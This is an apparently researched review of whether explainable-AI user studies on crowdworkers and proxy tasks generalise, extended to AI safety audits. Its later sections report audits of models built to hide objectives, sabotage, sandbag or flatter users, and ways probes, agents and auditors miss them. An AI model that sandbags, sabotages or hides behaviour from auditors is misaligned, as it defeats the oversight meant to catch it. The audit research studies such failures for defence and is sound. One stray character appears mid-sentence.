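# External validity of explainable AI user studies built on proxy tasks and crowdworkers

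## What explainable AI user studies are, and who takes part in them

Explainable AI (XAI) methods show people why an AI system gave the output it did. An XAI user study is an experiment that gives people such explanations and measures whether they make better decisions, understand the system, or follow it too readily. Researchers run most of these experiments on members of the public, with simplified tasks and little at stake. Other people then cite the results when they discuss doctors, fraud analysts or safety teams (the professionals at AI developers and testing bodies who examine models for dangerous or unintended behaviour). Whether the results apply to these groups is a question of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and measures.

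### A single trial

In one kind of explainable AI user study, a participant sees a photograph of, say, a lighthouse in a web browser, along with the AI's answer, "lighthouse". Over the photograph is a heatmap, a layer of colour marking the areas that counted most towards that answer, which may be the tower or the sea below it. The participant types a decision and moves on to the next photograph. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, many of which follow some version of this routine. The participants are most often crowdworkers, people who do short tasks or studies for pay through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

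Studies of the same explanation can reach different conclusions depending on what the experimenter asks participants. If the experimenter asks "What does the photograph show?", participants are doing the actual task. They make the decision the system exists to support, and can use the AI's answer or ignore it. If the experimenter hides the AI's answer and asks "What will the AI say?", participants are doing a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the real one. By Müller's count, 54.4% of the heatmap studies asked about the AI, 39.7% asked about the image, and the rest asked about both.

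Reliance means following the AI's advice, which researchers measure by what people do, while trust is an attitude that people report in questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Most experimenters in their review measured reliance by asking participants for two decisions on each case, one before the AI's advice appeared and one after. Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, as when a participant correctly answers "lighthouse", sees the AI answer "water tower" and switches. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.

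Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who reports 80% confidence on each of twenty photographs is well calibrated if they get sixteen right and overconfident if they get ten right. An explanation that sounds convincing could plausibly push people toward overconfidence.

Researchers need a comparison to measure the effect of an explanation, so one group usually sees the AI's answer alone. A more demanding design adds a placebo explanation, with random or irrelevant content, to test whether the content matters or only the presence of something that looks like a reason.

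Heatmaps are one type of explanation among several. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, separate local explanations, which give evidence for a particular recommendation, from global explanations, which describe how the system works overall. A bank's software might show a clerk that missed payments counted most against one applicant (local) or list the factors that weigh most across all applicants (global). Local explanations come in different forms:

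- Feature-based explanations rank the inputs by their influence. A heatmap does this for the regions of an image.
- Example-based explanations show similar cases.
- Counterfactual explanations give the change that would have led to a different answer, such as a smaller debt that would have won the applicant the loan.
- Rule-based explanations give the conditions that led to the answer.

Language models can also write out reasons in prose. Feature-based explanations are the most common type, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found them in 58 of 82 studies.

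Three kinds of validity matter in any such experiment. Internal validity is the degree to which the explanation, rather than some other difference between the groups, caused the result. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named for, such as whether a score called "understanding" reflects understanding. External validity, defined above, concerns whether the result holds for people, tasks and settings outside the experiment. A lighthouse experiment can have flawless internal and construct validity and still produce results that are of no use to a radiologist.

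### Three levels of evaluation

The standard scheme for classifying XAI evaluations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). It has three levels, distinguished by who takes part and what they do. Researchers still use the scheme. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, presents it as a systematic way to deal with the field's mixed results.

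**Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no human participants. The researcher uses a formal property as a proxy for clarity, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the property. They also accepted it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

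**Human-grounded evaluation** uses people on simplified tasks that lay people can do and that keep the essence of the target application. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input, and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what to change to get a different output.

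In **application-grounded evaluation**, domain experts do a task from their own jobs. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is doctors performing diagnoses. They also allowed a simpler or partial version of the task, to save the experts' time, and wanted the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans would help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) is a study of this kind. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, about twelve hours of data for each participant. They worked without AI, with an AI that gave only its answers, and with an AI that also showed its reasons. When they used the AI to check their work after a first pass, seeing the reasons improved median accuracy on individual events by roughly 30% over seeing the answers alone, though the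 checking took extra time.

The meaning of "proxy tasks" has shifted slightly since 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim used the phrase for evaluation without humans. Later writers, including Müller, use it for experiments in which people predict or judge the AI, and this usage has persisted.

People who cite the scheme rarely discuss its main condition, that the levels must inform one another. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which features of a real task a simplified one must preserve. To find out, they proposed building a large matrix with a row for every real-world task, a column for every explanation method, and the method's measured performance on the task in each cell. Statistical techniques could then extract the hidden factors that make two tasks alike. They guessed that these factors would include how much time the user has (a bedside decision must be quick, while a scientist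 may spend days with a model's outputs), how experienced the user is, whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole system, and which part of the problem no one has been able to specify.

They also acknowledged that the matrix would be expensive, since every cell requires a real application. Without the matrix, researchers must rely on their own judgement that a simplified task keeps the essence of radiology or fraud detection.

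Another weakness of the levels is that they combine participants and tasks. A study can differ from the real application in its task, as when radiologists guess an AI's output, or in its participants, as when crowdworkers make a complete loan decision. Readers can't tell from the level alone which difference to worry about.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI (XAI). Only 253 had a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. Three people with XAI backgrounds scored each of those papers by hand and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method on people in some form. Those 128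 make up 0.7% of the 18,254 papers, which is the figure people quote most readily.

The true percentage is at least that high, and probably much higher. The search paired words like "human" and "user" with words like "test", "trial" and "evaluation", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Müller, searching for heatmap experiments, found that abstracts often gave no sign of a user study at all. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) assembled 607 XAI papers that contain user studies, nearly five times Suh and colleagues' 128. Smith, a member of Suh's team, acknowledges in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the work that deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast". Suh and colleagues also calculated that even if their search was off by a factor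 of ten, the share would be only 7%.

The share of papers with user studies is higher in counts with a narrower base. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports user studies in 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, or 31%. Only 7 of the 100 papers that proposed a method compared it with a rival method in a user test. Drawing on two earlier reviews, Kraft and colleagues put the share of XAI evaluations with any user study at about 20% and the share with an application-grounded one at about 5%. User studies are in the minority in all of these counts, with shares ranging from under 1% to almost a third depending on the denominator.

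Part of the reason is probably that the field mostly publishes new methods. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify 617 XAI papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed new methods. Researchers can present a new algorithm with just automated scores and a few attractive examples.

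The user studies that do exist are of uneven quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many of the 128 papers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one. Pičulin and colleagues found similar problems in their 607 papers. Most lack a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, and most use participants and tasks that bear little resemblance to real users and applications.

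### Who the participants are

Four reviews recorded whom researchers recruit or have in mind: those by Müller, by Raees and Papangelis, by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, and by Peters and Carman. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, by Peters and Carman, examined 220 XAI user studies from 2012 to 2022.

| Review | Studies covered | Participants or intended users |
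|---|---|---|
| Müller | 68 studies of heatmaps | Lay people 61.8%, not reported 16.2%, domain experts 8.8%, technical background 7.4%, AI experts 5.9% |
| Raees and Papangelis | 22 studies of appropriate reliance | Lay people or crowdworkers in 20, domain or AI users in 2 |
| Peters and Carman | 220 user studies of all kinds | Lay users only 69.1%, technical experts only 10.5%, domain experts only 6.4%, mixed groups most of the rest |
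| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 studies in healthcare | People with formal medical training in 75 |

Müller treats 61.8% as the minimum share of studies that used lay people. The studies that did not describe their participants presumably used lay people too, which would bring the share to 78%. The images mostly suit lay participants, since 69.1% of the studies used general collections of pictures that anyone can classify.

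The reliance figure is more troubling for anyone interested in overreliance among professionals. Raees and Papangelis included only peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, so their 22 papers contain some of the most careful measurements available, and nearly all of these come from novices. In seven of the studies, the experimenters simulated the AI's advice. Half of the 22 papers acknowledge the limits of testing lay people on tasks outside their expertise.

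Peters and Carman found that 68.2% of the 220 papers they reviewed contained conclusions about "users", "people" or "humans" in general, or otherwise presented the result as if it held across contexts. Of those 150 papers, 127 gave no justification for their sample size. A paper counted if it had one broad sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if it carefully qualified its claims elsewhere. A present-tense claim such as "people prefer" could count, while "participants preferred" would not. The figure therefore measures how researchers word their conclusions. It shows that researchers claimed broader results than they had demonstrated, not that two thirds of the findings fail in other contexts.

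Researchers often assume that their participants are lay users. In 107 of the 152 studies aimed only at lay users, Peters and Carman found no sign that researchers had asked participants about a technical background, so some of them may have been programmers.

Healthcare is the exception. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found people with formal medical training in 75 of 82 studies (91%), partly because they had excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. Including those papers would lower the share to 75%, still far above the other reviews. "Formal training" also covers students and residents; 56 of the studies included people with substantial practical experience. The集 studies were small, with an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the quantitative ones had 16 or fewer.

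### Why researchers use crowdworkers

Doshi-Velez and Kim noted in 2017 that using lay participants gives researchers a larger pool to recruit from and costs less than paying highly trained experts. Recent studies have indeed been inexpensive. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations of credit decisions, recruited 320 people on Prolific and paid each $6.10 for an estimated 15 minutes, for a total of $1,952 in participants' pay. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) paid participants 6 euros for half an hour.

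Numbers like 320 come from a calculation of statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Take two equal groups, a 5% risk of a false alarm and the customary 80% power. The number of people each group needs is roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A medium effect (d = 0.5) takes about 64 people per group, and an effect half as large takes about 256. The researchers behind *Explanation Navigator* had six groups and a medium effect in mind, and their version of the calculation gave 53 per group, or 318 in total. A crowd platform can supply that many people. Eight sleep professionals split into two groups of four could reliably reveal only a difference of two standard deviations or more, which is enormous. Kraft and colleagues instead had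 the same people work under every condition, so that each person served as their own comparison.

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists one study with 9 air traffic controllers, another with 44 cardiologists and a third with 506 general users, which shows how much smaller expert samples can be. A bigger budget would hardly help recruit some specialists. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) concerns explanations of what single units in a neural network respond to. It calls the chance of finding experts in that field through a crowd platform negligible because so few exist worldwide.

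Platforms let researchers filter participants, but mostly for diligence. For the chess-puzzle experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Mechanical Turk workers needed a 95% approval rate, at least 100 completed jobs and residence in the United States. The advertisement asked only for a basic grasp of the rules of chess. Participants can easily lie about their background, and payment gives them a reason to. *PatchLens* (2026) tested teaching tools for people with no formal AI training and paid $12 for about an hour. Four people resubmitted the entry survey with a different AI background until they qualified, and the researchers caught and removed them.

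A large sample gives a precise estimate for the kind of people in it, but Peters and Carman warn that those people can still be uniform in the characteristics that matter. In *Explanation Navigator*, 81% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with how credit limit applications work. Recruiting another 320 such people would not show how a credit officer behaves.

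## Stating the claim, and what has been tested on safety teams directly

Suppose a manager at an AI company reads that explanations led crowdworkers to follow wrong advice, and concludes that the company's safety team should stop using tools that explain model behaviour. The conclusion may be right, but the manager hasn't first written down what is supposed to carry over, from whom, and to whom.

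### Four kinds of claim

A result about explanations can support four kinds of claim. From the easiest to support to the hardest, they are:

- Existence: the effect can occur. Explanations can make people follow wrong advice.
- Direction: the effect points the same way elsewhere. Explanations also make safety researchers follow wrong advice more often.
- Size: the effect is about as large elsewhere. If overreliance rose by ten percentage points among crowdworkers, it rises by about ten among safety researchers.
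- Ranking: one explanation method beats another elsewhere. If crowdworkers did better with similar examples than with heatmaps, so will the safety team.

One sound experiment, however artificial, is enough to support an existence claim, which says only that an effect can occur. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on this ground in "In Defense of External Invalidity" (1983). He argued that researchers often want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, not to predict the real world, and that the result can be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. For example, if crowdworkers follow wrong advice more often when a random heatmap comes with it, then explanations don't persuade people only through their content. That conclusion holds even if the experimental task, such as classifying lighthouses, isn't one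 that people do for work.

Mook added that artificiality can strengthen a generalisation. If people defer to a heatmap even when they can see the lighthouse for themselves, they might defer more when they can't check the answer.

His defence covers only researchers who make no claim about the world outside the study, so it doesn't cover the manager or the many XAI papers in Peters and Carman's review that draw conclusions about "users" in general. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that nearly all laboratory studies in economics are meant to show something about behaviour elsewhere, namely the direction of an effect. Levitt and List (2006), the best-known critics of such experiments, also considered them useful for qualitative insights, though poorly suited to precise estimates.

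Kessler and Vesterlund explain the difference between direction and size with a model they take from the economists Falk and Heckman. Write the outcome as a function of everything that affects it:

Y = f(X₁, X*)

Here Y could be the rate of overreliance, X₁ whether people see an explanation, and X* all the other causes, such as experience, time pressure and the difficulty of the case. An experimenter changes X₁ and leaves X* at whatever values the study happens to have. The size of the effect carries over in general only if the function has the form

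Y = βX₁ + g(X*)

so that the explanation adds the same amount, β, whatever the other causes are. Direction needs less. Y must move consistently one way as X₁ increases, and no change in X* may reverse that movement.

In an invented example, explanations raise overreliance by 10 percentage points among novices, and each year of experience lowers that effect by 2 points. Among people with two years of experience, explanations raise overreliance by only 6 points, so the direction of the effect carries over but its size does not. Among people with eight years, explanations reduce overreliance by 6 points. A claim about the effect's direction therefore needs an argument that nothing about the new people or the new task reverses the effect.

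Economists have some reassuring evidence on whether results from students hold for professionals. In experiments with students, the winners of auctions tend to be those who overestimated the item's value, so they overpay. Kessler and Vesterlund report that professionals make the same mistake. They also cite a review of 13 studies that allow a comparison between professionals and students in standard laboratory games. Professionals came closer to the predictions of economic theory in only one of them. But these comparisons change the people and keep the task the same, while the manager wants to change both.

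Claims that one method beats another are fragile because they depend on the gap between two effects, which is often smaller than either effect. Suppose similar examples improve crowdworkers' accuracy by 6 points and heatmaps improve it by 4. If each effect can shift by 3 points in a new setting, both methods will still help, but heatmaps could be ahead by 7 points to 3. A ranking based on a very large gap would be more likely to hold. When two reasonable methods suit different questions, a crowd experiment gives a safety team little reason to choose one over the other.

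### Five parts of a claim

The usual way to break up a question of external validity is by four things that can vary: the people (or other units), the treatment, the measured outcome and the setting. This division comes from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, quoted in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023).

Listing the task separately helps in studies of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts the textbook's framework, asks researchers to state the population, task, organisational context and AI system for which they expect a finding to hold. It recommends treating a single study as evidence about that configuration rather than about AI in general.

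Here is the manager's claim in five parts, with a typical heatmap experiment on one side and a safety team's investigation on the other.

| Part | Heatmap experiment | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lay people, each working alone | A few specialists who share evidence, or one specialist with AI agents |
| Task | Name the object in a photograph, or guess the AI's answer | Decide whether a model has a hidden behaviour, and which |
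| Treatment | One ready-made heatmap for each photograph | Several tools, some of them home-made, which the team uses as it likes |
| Outcome | Share of correct decisions over many photographs | One verdict for each model, perhaps with a probability |
| Setting | Minutes in a browser for a small payment | Hours or weeks at work, with a release decision to follow |

All five parts differ, but the difference in where the advice comes from is easy to miss. In the heatmap experiment, the AI gives advice about a photograph, and people can over-rely on it. On a safety team, the model is under investigation and the tools give the advice, so overreliance means believing a tool's wrong reading of the model. Someone who applies a crowd result on "overreliance on AI" to a safety team has to decide whether these are the same behaviour. They might be, since in both cases a person accepts a plausible account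 without checking it, but no one has shown that they are.

### How safety teams work

Safety teams spend much longer on a case than crowdworkers do. In the blind audits below, investigators examine models without knowing what hidden behaviour, if any, other researchers have put into them. The time limits range from two hours to 160 person-hours for a set of five models, and real investigations can take weeks. Investigators therefore have time to doubt a tool, test it and come back to it, which a crowdworker with fifteen minutes and twenty photographs does not.

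They are also looking for rare events. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 200, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A safety team would need to read about 600 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. In a heatmap experiment, the experimenter gives participants each case, whereas a safety team has to find the case first. A tool that finds the relevant conversation may therefore be more useful to the team than one that explains a conversation it already has.

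Members often work in groups and build or adapt their own tools. They know where those tools are weak, which could make them more sceptical than a crowdworker looking at a polished display, but they could also be more attached to the tools. They also increasingly delegate the reading to AI agents, which hold conversations with the model, search the results and write reports. Each report is itself a prose explanation of the model's behaviour, and its reader must decide how far to believe it.

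Outside a test, nobody tells a safety team whether its verdict on a model was right. Radiologists can sometimes find out from a biopsy, and fraud analysts from a customer's complaint. A team that clears a model with a well-hidden flaw may never learn of the mistake, so it has little chance to correct its confidence.

### Blind audits with human investigators

A few research groups have tested safety researchers directly. In a blind audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. The fourth team had access to the model only from outside. This result does not isolate the effect of inside access, because only one team lacked it and that team also had different members.

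In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They used five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, along with scores and summary reports. One researcher, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

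The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but for the other two models the overall summary left out those examples, and the average scores looked much like those of the harmless models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. This is an example of a professional not over-relying on an AI's written account, but it involves only one person, who had unusual experience of this exact job. The sabotaging models were also easy to catch by design, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

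The outcome was very different when the models were hard to read. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set one team of researchers against another in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The investigating team of three or four people received five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The opposing team had given some of the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms. The investigators had 160 person-hours for a first round, then 80 more in which they could also retrain the models to bring out hidden abilities. They didn't learn their first-round results before starting the second.

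The safety team classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. They also estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging, so this is one of the few sources of data on a safety team's confidence.

| Model | Truth | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
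| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first round, the team wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models. In the second round, the team gave both Maple and Oak 49%. Both fell below the 50% threshold, so one counted as a correct answer and the other as a mistake.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probabilities like these. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability p and the truth o, which is 1 if the model was sandbagging and 0 if it wasn't:

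Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The team's probabilities score 0.63 in the first round and 0.45 in the second, so it would have done better by always answering 50%. The probabilities in Anthropic's audit score about 0.10 at worst.

Taylor and colleagues warn that the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. To win, it had to put at least 90% on every sandbagger and no more than 50% on every harmless model, which rewards bold answers. But exaggeration can't explain all of the error, because the score would still be 0.46 if every first-round figure above 90% were lowered to 75%. A bigger reservation is that the result comes from a single team facing colleagues who were trying to fool it. In an easier practice game with the same set-up, the team raised no false alarms and caught one of the two sandbaggers.

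How the team used its tools is more informative than its score. It had trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being deceptive. On Cedar, the probes gave a strong, consistent and correct warning across many tests. The team didn't trust them enough to act on it, because the probes also fired on harmless habits of speech and the team couldn't be sure what they were detecting. This is underreliance, the opposite of what the manager fears, by experts using a tool they had built. On Oak, the team's checks showed that one set of probes wasn't working, and the team rightly ignored them.

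The same people relied too heavily on other evidence. Taylor and colleagues blame the first-round defeat on over-reliance on reading conversations and trying different prompts. AI agents did some of the reading and wrote fluent accounts of suspicious behaviour in harmless models. One agent noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on a test and suggested that the model might have aimed for a middling score to avoid suspicion. So within one audit, specialists believed weak evidence in readable prose and discounted better evidence that was hard to read. One team is too little evidence for a general rule, but anyone claiming that explanations make safety researchers overreliant needs to specify the kind of explanation.

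### AuditBench and AI investigators

Human audits are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human investigator with an AI agent. Their collection, AuditBench, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, or quietly favouring one country's interests. Asking a model about its hidden behaviour rarely reveals it. The agent questions a model, then submits up to ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. The experiment included 16 attempts for each combination of model and one of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

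The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when its only tool was ordinary conversation. It did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's input and output text. The best three used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, did less well. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

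Results failed to carry over even within the benchmark, which bears directly on the four kinds of claim. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the hidden behaviours into the models in several ways. The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on two others, even though the investigator agent, the tools and the list of behaviours were the same. On the models that were hardest to audit, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with conversation alone, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

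The ranking of tools also changed with the behaviour the model was hiding. When the agent could read reports from Petri, a separate automated auditor, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for conversation alone. For models that withheld information out of concern for animals, it succeeded 37 times with the reports and 60 times with conversation alone. A ranking that crowdworkers established with photographs is therefore unlikely to help a safety team choose between tools.

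Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. They checked each tool's output on its own, asking whether it contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. This resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally-grounded evaluation, since nobody has to use the output. Tools that passed often failed to help the agent, for three reasons:

- The agent used a good tool too little. In two thirds of the attempts that offered one simple text tool, it never used it.
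- It followed the tool's suggestions and stopped exploring. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them.
- It had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, the reports described the behaviour directly, and agents still mistook it for flattery.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that tests of a tool in isolation may mislead people about its practical value. This result may not hold for human users, however, because AuditBench used an AI agent in their place, much as XAI research often uses crowdworkers in place of experts. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between a tool's results in isolation and its value to an agent may narrow as agents improve. People might use the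 tools better than this agent did, or they might tire after twenty pages of output and use them worse.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Teams that delegate investigations to agents need to know which tools help agents, and AuditBench comes close to testing that. It offers no data on whether a human researcher becomes overconfident after reading a tool's output.

Another limitation of both AuditBench and the human audits is that researchers planted the hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a model than ones that arise on their own.

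### What the direct tests leave unmeasured

To find out what a tool contributes, researchers need to randomly assign it to some investigators and compare them with similar investigators who don't have it. None of the human audits above did this. The researcher in Anthropic's audit always had the automated auditor's conversations, and Taylor's team had probes for all five models. The audits' success or failure is therefore evidence about the combination of people, tools, time and targets.

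The closest controlled comparison again uses AI agents. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading names in the prompt. They tested which changes to the prompt would alter each behaviour, then asked agents to predict the results. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. This result held across two investigated models and three families of predicting agents, despite repeated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

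Karvonen and colleagues picked those three tools because each had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. The tools did not help when the behaviours were natural and the question was about causes. They usually described the prompt feature and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the conversation, but almost never stated how one led to the other. Some readings helped, but misleading ones cancelled out the benefit. The paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours transfer to natural ones.

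This doesn't prove that such tools are useless to safety teams. Most of the behaviours were simple. The agents also had to predict what the model would do, whereas Anthropic's safety researchers more often use the tools to investigate what a model believed while it was misbehaving, a question that experiments don't answer. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable for this, but they point out that most of the case studies in Anthropic's system cards (the documents a developer publishes about testing a new model) don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone. Without that comparison, they write, "we generally cannot tell how much additional evidence came from our interpretability tools".

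Sample size is a further obstacle. Suppose that half of all teams find a hidden behaviour without a certain tool, and 80% find it with the tool. An experiment would need 39 teams in each group to detect even this huge improvement at the usual 80% power. If each team needed the 160 person-hours of Taylor's first round, the experiment would take about 12,500 person-hours, or six years of one person's full-time work. The human audits described here involved four teams, one person and one team. They can show that a safety team can be badly overconfident and can ignore a tool that is right, but not how often either happens. The nearest experiments on larger groups of professionals studied data scientists, who also use explanation tools to inspect models.

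Calibration has received the least attention. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured safety researchers' own confidence with and without explanation tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of AI models, proposes similar experiments. People given an explanation would predict a model's behaviour, find the cause of an error or suggest a fix, and researchers would compare their prediction scores with those of people given no explanation. The survey adds that expertise could distort the results, because an explanation that is clear to a specialist in model internals may be unclear to a domain expert, and vice versa.

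Researchers have made more progress on the tools' confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no examples to calibrate against, so the study recommends ranking the answers by confidence and checking the top ones by hand. With the two recommended methods, a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one more than 66% of the time for every oracle tested, compared with 50% by chance. This ranking saves some work but puts many wrong answers near the top of the list. Whether auditors would catch them would have to be tested with people.

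## Checking the task: predicting the AI versus making the decision

Once the manager has written down the parts of the claim, it makes sense to check the task first, because changing it can reverse a result. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with different tasks that used the same pictures, the same AI and the same kind of participants, but favoured different explanations.

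### The meal experiments

In both experiments, crowdworkers looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised, and participants saw one kind in each half of the session. They could sometimes spot a mistake from the explanation, as when the list for a plate of apples and beets included avocado and bacon.

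In the proxy task, participants saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the actual task, they saw the AI's answer and decided for themselves about the fat. "Correct" in the table therefore means matching the AI in the proxy task and the truth in the actual task.

| | Proxy task | Actual task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants kept | 183 | 102, of whom 65 saw explanations |
| Preferred examples | 62% | 37% |
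| Preferred ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Trust with examples (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct with examples when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Correct with ingredient lists when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred and trusted the examples more, while those who had to judge the food themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. However, the second group made more mistakes by following the AI when they used the lists.

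In the actual task's two comparison groups, the 18 people who worked without any AI got 46% of the plates right, and the 19 who saw only the AI's answers got 68%. People who also saw explanations got 74%. Explanations improved decisions, but someone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by how much attention people pay to the explanations. People avoid mental effort when they can. In the proxy task they can't, because predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, so they prefer the explanation that demands less effort. Participants in the proxy task did rate the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). In the actual task, as in most real work, people can ignore the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that participants did this with the lists, and perhaps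 also took the harder explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

A third study gave this account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task in the laboratory while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and nine trusted them more, which resembles the proxy result even though they were making real decisions about the food. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to talk about the explanations made people attend to them, much as the proxy task did.

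### How far the meal experiments go

The reversal in preferences is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of 25 percentage points between groups of 183 and 65 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

Its cause is less certain, because the two experiments differed in more than the question. The proxy task paid $2 for about seven minutes (roughly $17 an hour), and the actual task paid $5 for about ten (roughly $30 an hour). The explanations were also worded differently. In the actual task, the text above the examples or ingredients also stated whether they met the fat threshold, which may have made a bare list of ingredients more useful. The researchers measured mental demand only in the proxy task, so they have no direct evidence that people found the lists too demanding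 in the actual task, where they supposedly skipped them.

The think-aloud study only partly fits the attention account. Its participants differed from the crowdworkers in education and were in a room with a researcher, and either difference could have changed their preferences. Many of them also agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw examples, the opposite of what happened online.

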